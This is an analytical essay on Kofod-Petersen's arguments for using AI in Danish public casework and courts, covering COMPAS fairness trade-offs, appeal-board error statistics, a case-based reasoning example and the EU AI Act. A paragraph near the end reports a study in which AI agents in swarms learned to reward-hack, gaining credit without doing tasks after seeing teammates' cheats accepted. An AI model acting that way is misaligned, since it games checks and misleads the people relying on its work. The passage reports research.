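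A badly chosen measure of success can hide a loss. The University of Copenhagen reported in March 2026 that doctors at Danish hospitals were spending hours correcting errors made by AI meant to streamline clinical documentation. A trial that timed only the writing would have missed the time spent on corrections. This matters beyond hospitals because the Danish state, municipalities and regions agreed in December 2025 on three large AI projects. The parliamentary ombudsman's note *Storskalaprojekter mv* gives summarizing conversations with citizens as an example of their use.

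### A moving target

Most of these studies cover systems that are already old. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) and reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). An authority that began a two-year requirement document in October 2025 would be only halfway through it by November 2026, and its assumptions about what AI can do would already be badly out of date.

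A seller who promised to replace freelancers with Fable 5.2 would still be overselling, because the model falls short on nearly six projects in ten. In Anthropic's table, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also score only about 21 percent each. Models differ so much that "AI" is far too broad a description of what to buy.

General test scores won't settle the choice either. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, but the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. A buyer who relied on the index would have missed the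 gap, which supports Kofod-Petersen's insistence on a proper test. The models also rated their own output above better human work, so buyers shouldn't let them do the grading.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The program had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days. A technology that can do this is not weak, but the task had an unusual advantage. The old program already showed what the new one should do, and few offices have anything so exact to check against. The case also fits badly with the rule of looking for problems that people are bad at. Engineers are good at translating code, but they are slow and expensive, and a buyer who followed the rule strictly would have passed the job over.

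## Human decisions as the standard for AI

Kofod-Petersen's rule of looking for problems that people handle badly fits his low opinion of human decisions in general. He listed human failings on a 2024 slide: people estimate risk very badly and confuse it with desire, they are biased, they can keep track of only about seven things at once, and they struggle to put into words what they know how to do. Another slide lists the marks of a good decision, including consistency, traceability, transparency and reproducibility. Even a simple program can do better than a person on some of these, since it can treat identical applications the same way on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon.

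Kofod-Petersen's view of human decisions is the part of his thinking that least fits the label of skeptic. He distrusts the sales talk about AI, but he also thinks AI's critics judge people too leniently.

### The argument

Asked in 2020 to define responsible AI, he told Response-ability.tech that it doesn't exist. His remarks from there on amount to an argument:

1. AI is amoral, so only people's use of it can be responsible or irresponsible.
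2. Unethical AI automates what people were already doing.
3. People are therefore a poor gold standard, and a decision should meet the same requirements whoever or whatever makes it.
4. Engineers can take software apart and correct it, which nobody can do to a judge.
5. So some decisions, possibly including prison sentences, should go to software.

The claim that people, not AI systems, bear moral responsibility is plausible. Dorfler and Cuthbert (2024) argue that AI cannot be a moral agent because it cannot doubt itself, but we don't need a theory of doubt to see that a bridge isn't responsible for its own collapse. When a bridge falls, we look for the people who designed, built and inspected it. Responsibility for AI likewise extends beyond its use, since whoever picks the training data makes choices long before there is a user. Kofod-Petersen worries, with good reason, that people use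 a misbehaving system as an excuse, and that this closes the debate about their own conduct.

### American sentencing software

His example for step 2 was an American system trained on thousands of verdicts to predict how many years in prison a defendant should get. He said that if the result was unethical, it mirrored the courts. He didn't name the system, but the most likely candidate is COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, which was the subject of heated public debate from 2016 onwards.

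If he meant COMPAS, he misdescribed it. COMPAS uses criminal records and a questionnaire to score the risk that a defendant will offend again, from 1 to 10. Some judges have looked at the score when sentencing, but COMPAS doesn't propose a sentence. The difference matters for his argument. If programmers fit a function to past verdicts, the "right answer" $y_i$ in each example is whatever the judge decided, so the function with the smallest error is the one that best imitates judges. That would be his mirror, and people would still be the gold standard. A function fitted to reoffending can disagree with the judges and be right. Human habits still affect it, though, because the data record arrests, and police don't watch every neighbourhood equally.

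Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, for *Machine Bias* (2016). Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with such a score reoffended.

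Both sides had their numbers right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool catches 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of its warnings are correct in each group. In the first group it flags 50 people, of whom 20 are false alarms, so it wrongly flags 40 percent of the 50 who would have stayed out of trouble. In the second it flags 20 people with 8 false alarms, which is 10 percent of the harmless 80. In general,

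$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends, $v$ the share of warnings that are correct and $t$ the share of reoffenders the tool catches. If $p$ differs between the groups, $v$ and $t$ can't both be equal without the false alarm rates coming apart, except when the tool never raises a false alarm. Chouldechova set out this conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

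Engineers can "fiddle around in the engine room", as Kofod-Petersen put it, but they can't deliver every kind of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose among them. The same limit applies to a judge who goes by a feeling for who is dangerous, but hardly anybody calculates the judge's false alarm rate, which is a point in Kofod-Petersen's favour.

Northpointe treated the formula behind COMPAS, its software for predicting reoffending, as a trade secret, so defendants couldn't examine it. Eric Loomis objected to this in Wisconsin, and in 2016 the state's supreme court let judges keep considering the scores, provided that they came with written warnings and didn't decide the sentence. A court could insist on an open formula instead and might lose very little accuracy. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was right about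 65 percent of the time. Groups of untrained people recruited online did about as well, and so did a simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. Kofod-Petersen had allowed for such a formula, saying that the software he wanted in courtrooms "could be just statistics".

The best evidence for step 5 concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have reduced the failures bail is meant to prevent, such as missed court dates, by up to 25 percent in New York without jailing more people. They based this estimate on past records and did not test the algorithm in a live court. Bail also suits prediction unusually well because the judge's main question is what the defendant will do next. Sentencing must also reflect the seriousness of the crime, which data on reoffending cannot determine.

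### "AI-systems" and "humans"

In 2024 Kofod-Petersen jokingly compared AI systems with humans on two consecutive slides. The first has an English warning that many AI systems are opaque, complex and unpredictable, which can make it hard to check whether a decision respected people's fundamental rights. The second repeats the warning with "humans" in place of "AI-systems". The first version appears almost word for word in the European Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI, which has "AI technologies" instead of "AI-systems".

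The joke works because the altered version is true. But lawmakers saw long ago that officials are opaque and wrote rules to deal with it. Danish authorities must let citizens comment on the important facts, keep notes and explain the result, and officials with a conflict of interest must stay out of the case. The altered passage therefore supports putting machines under equivalent controls, but it doesn't justify worrying less about them. He seems to have been arguing for such controls, since a later slide is headed "Human or machine – same ethics".

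Københavns Kommune (2024), the municipality of Copenhagen, accepts that citizens' rights and the rules of casework still apply when a computer does the work. In August 2022 it was running 82 software robots (programs that carry out routine steps) and seven AI systems. It is harder to know what criteria the systems use. In 2026 Folketingets Ombudsmand, the parliamentary ombudsman, asked the municipality for a list of its AI projects. For projects that use machine learning to find patterns, for instance to decide whom to inspect, he also asked whether the municipality has insight into the criteria.

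### How bad is municipal casework?

Besides freight, Kofod-Petersen's other example of something people do badly was casework. His slide gives figures from Ankestyrelsen, the national board that hears appeals in social and employment cases. About 24 percent of the municipal cases it sees contain formal errors, and it reverses about 30 percent (5,554 cases).

Ankestyrelsen's reports support both figures. Ankestyrelsen (2023) found formal errors in 24 percent of some 18,600 municipal cases in 2022. The board's annual account, Ankestyrelsen (2023), gives 5,557 reversals out of 18,419, and the difference of three probably comes from routine updates to its records. The rates had changed little by 2024, when the formal-error rate was still 24 percent, according to Ankestyrelsen (2025), and Ankestyrelsen put reversals at 31 percent.

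"Reversed" sounds worse than it is, however. The board changed or annulled 2,043 of the decisions from 2022 and sent the other 3,514 back for the municipality to reconsider. Ankestyrelsen (2023) points out that a returned case can end with the same result for the citizen, and it lists among the causes of reversal important new information, which needn't be the caseworker's fault. He also claims on the slide that the reasons municipalities give "typically" fall short of the law. Unless he had another study in mind, "typically" is too strong. Faulty reasons were the most common formal error, but the board found them in only 10 percent of cases.

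The bigger problem is that these are all appealed cases. Social- og Boligministeriet's *Læsevejledning til danmarkskort over omgørelsesprocenter i klagesager* (2025), a reading guide to the figures, gives the example of a municipality that makes 516 decisions. Citizens appeal 12 of them and the board reverses 7, a reversal rate of 58 percent, but those 7 are 1.4 percent of all decisions. The board has not reviewed the other 504, so on these numbers alone the share it would reverse could be anything from 1.4 to 99 percent. People who appeal are also not a random sample, because they are unhappy with the result and have the energy to fight it. The social affairs minister, Sophie Hæstorp Andersen, gave a similar warning in a letter from Social- og Boligministeriet (2025), even though the reversal rate in her area had just risen from 38.6 to 44.9 percent.

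Kofod-Petersen knew that appeals don't reveal every error, and guessed that there were large "dark figures" of errors that never come to light. He may be right. Ankestyrelsen found legal defects in 51 percent of the municipal cases it reviewed about companions for disabled adults, though that is only one small scheme.

The board's statistics also complicate his argument. In appeals over work injuries, which a specialised national authority decides first, only 3 percent of cases had formal errors. In the municipality of Ballerup, the rate fell from 47 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2024, mostly because it got much better at gathering the facts before deciding and at meeting deadlines. Both offices are staffed by people. Appeals can differ from place to place, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the trouble lies in how a municipality organises its work, which managers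 can change, and less in human limits.

### One case in four steps

He proposed using case-based reasoning for casework, and the slide gives a question or instruction for each of the method's four steps. Suppose Karen, who uses a wheelchair, is moving house and asks her municipality to move the automatic door opener it gave her.

In the *Retrieve* step, the program compares Karen's application with old ones, giving a weight of 0.5 to the disability, 0.3 to the kind of request and 0.2 to the housing. The case of a man who got a new door opener scores 1, 0.4 and 0.5 on these, for a total of 0.72. The case of a woman who was refused help moving her stairlift scores 0.8, 1 and 1, for a total of 0.90, so the program picks the refusal.

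In the *reuse* step, the program checks whether the known solution needs adapting. According to the old letter, the woman owned the stairlift and was responsible for its upkeep. The program replaces "stairlift" with "door opener" and leaves the rest unchanged.

*Revise* means testing the solution. A caseworker compares the draft with current law, and it fails. Ankestyrelsen describes a real case in which a municipality refused a door opener on the same grounds and the board overruled it. A request like Karen's counts as an application for help with the new home, so she gets the opener if she still needs it.

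*Retain* is the step of checking whether there was anything new to learn. The program stores Karen's case with the ruling, and ideally someone marks the stairlift refusal as out of date.

Without the third step, the program would have repeated an old mistake, as he predicts in step 2 of his argument. The board had received quite a few refusals with the same mistake, so a store of past cases could easily contain several.

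Critics of automated decisions worry about scale, and Karen's case shows why. A caseworker who misreads a rule harms only that caseworker's applicants, while the same mistake in a program shared by all 98 Danish municipalities would harm applicants in all of them, and many would never appeal. Once noticed, though, the mistake would be easier to fix, because the shared program needs correcting only once, whereas the board now has to publish its ruling and hope that 98 municipalities apply it. Since the harm would continue until somebody noticed, there is a strong reason to check a random sample of decisions rather than wait for complaints.

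Citizens also have a right to a reason, and a decision without one can be invalid. The program can show its precedent, but "we refused somebody similar" isn't a legal reason until a person connects it to the law and to Karen's circumstances. His first step formally leaves the municipality accountable for whatever the program drafts, but a caseworker who approves hundreds of drafts, nearly all of them correct, may well stop reading them.

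### Failures that nobody taught

Kofod-Petersen said he couldn't think of a single example of unethical AI that wasn't just automated human behaviour. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), published before he said this, describes a possible counterexample, software that picks American patients for extra care. Its designers used future costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software treated them as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients picked from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The case partly fits his claim, since the unequal spending was human behaviour. But the bias also came from a bad choice of what to predict, which the software didn't learn from any doctor's decision.

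AI agents that work in teams are a harder test. Sumer Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026). Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without properly doing it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

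In the sentencing example, the software repeats the decisions it learned from, so the remedy is to fix those decisions. But a town hall with honest caseworkers could still end up with cheating agents, and cleaning up its old files wouldn't help. People also cheat and copy colleagues who get away with it, and language models may have picked up the habit from text that people wrote. However, stretching step 2 to cover any fault that some human has ever had means it no longer helps anyone find the cause.

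### Doctors and simulated patients

The strongest recent evidence for step 3, that people are a poor gold standard, comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science*, which Microsoft AI summarises in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

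A generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist, so the 36 percent is a harsh measure of doctors. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still 33 points. The simulation left out frightened patients, misleading answers and the physical examination, any of which could narrow or widen the gap. Even so, given these results, it would be strange to keep judging a diagnostic system solely by how well it agrees with a generalist.

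But a diagnosis has a right answer that doesn't depend on what any doctor thinks. The number of years a burglary deserves has no such answer. The standard for sentencing comes from laws people wrote and judgments they made, so a system that ignored all of them couldn't be more accurate than a judge. Casework is in between. Whether a municipality missed a deadline is a fact, but how much help Karen needs is partly a judgment.

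### Customers, regulators and courts

Kofod-Petersen would rather have customers than regulators push companies to handle data sensibly. He told Response-ability.tech that there was room for some regulation, but that it was "far too difficult" and amounted to admitting defeat. He hoped instead that companies that handled data sensibly would win more customers. He admitted that this was slow, since people don't realise that they give up their data in exchange for free services, and suggested dividing Facebook's value by its number of users to find out what each user is worth. He also said that the only sustainable business model at the time depended on doing things improperly.

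Customer pressure works only if customers can judge what they are buying, and he doubted that even professional buyers of AI could. Customers must also be able to go elsewhere, but a defendant can't take a trial to a competing court, and Karen can't get her door opener from the municipality next door. His preferred remedy is therefore unavailable in courts and municipal services, the two places where he most wanted to use AI. By 2024 he sounded more resigned to regulation, and in a slide on the EU's AI Act he reminded the audience that all the other rules still apply.

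Küçüksu and Olsen find in *AI i den offentlige sektor* that Denmark has no single legal framework for AI-supported decisions that use personal data, and they describe the result as a "digital graveyard". A government order on municipal use of AI with personal data followed in January 2026. The MP Kirsten Normann Andersen had asked whether AI support for casework counts as high-risk under the AI Act (Folketinget, 2025). The Act's high-risk list includes systems that help authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, with exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks. A program that drafts Karen's refusal would probably count as high-risk.

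Software that helps a court establish facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case is high-risk too. Suppliers must document how it works, manage its risks and allow people to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for such systems. The Act also bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that somebody will commit a crime, though Denmark is exempt from that ban because of its opt-out from EU justice policy.

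Kofod-Petersen said that it shouldn't matter who makes a decision. The EU's lawmakers took a different view on courts. The preamble to the AI Act allows AI to support judges but reserves the final decision for a human, and it makes no exception for software that turns out to judge better.
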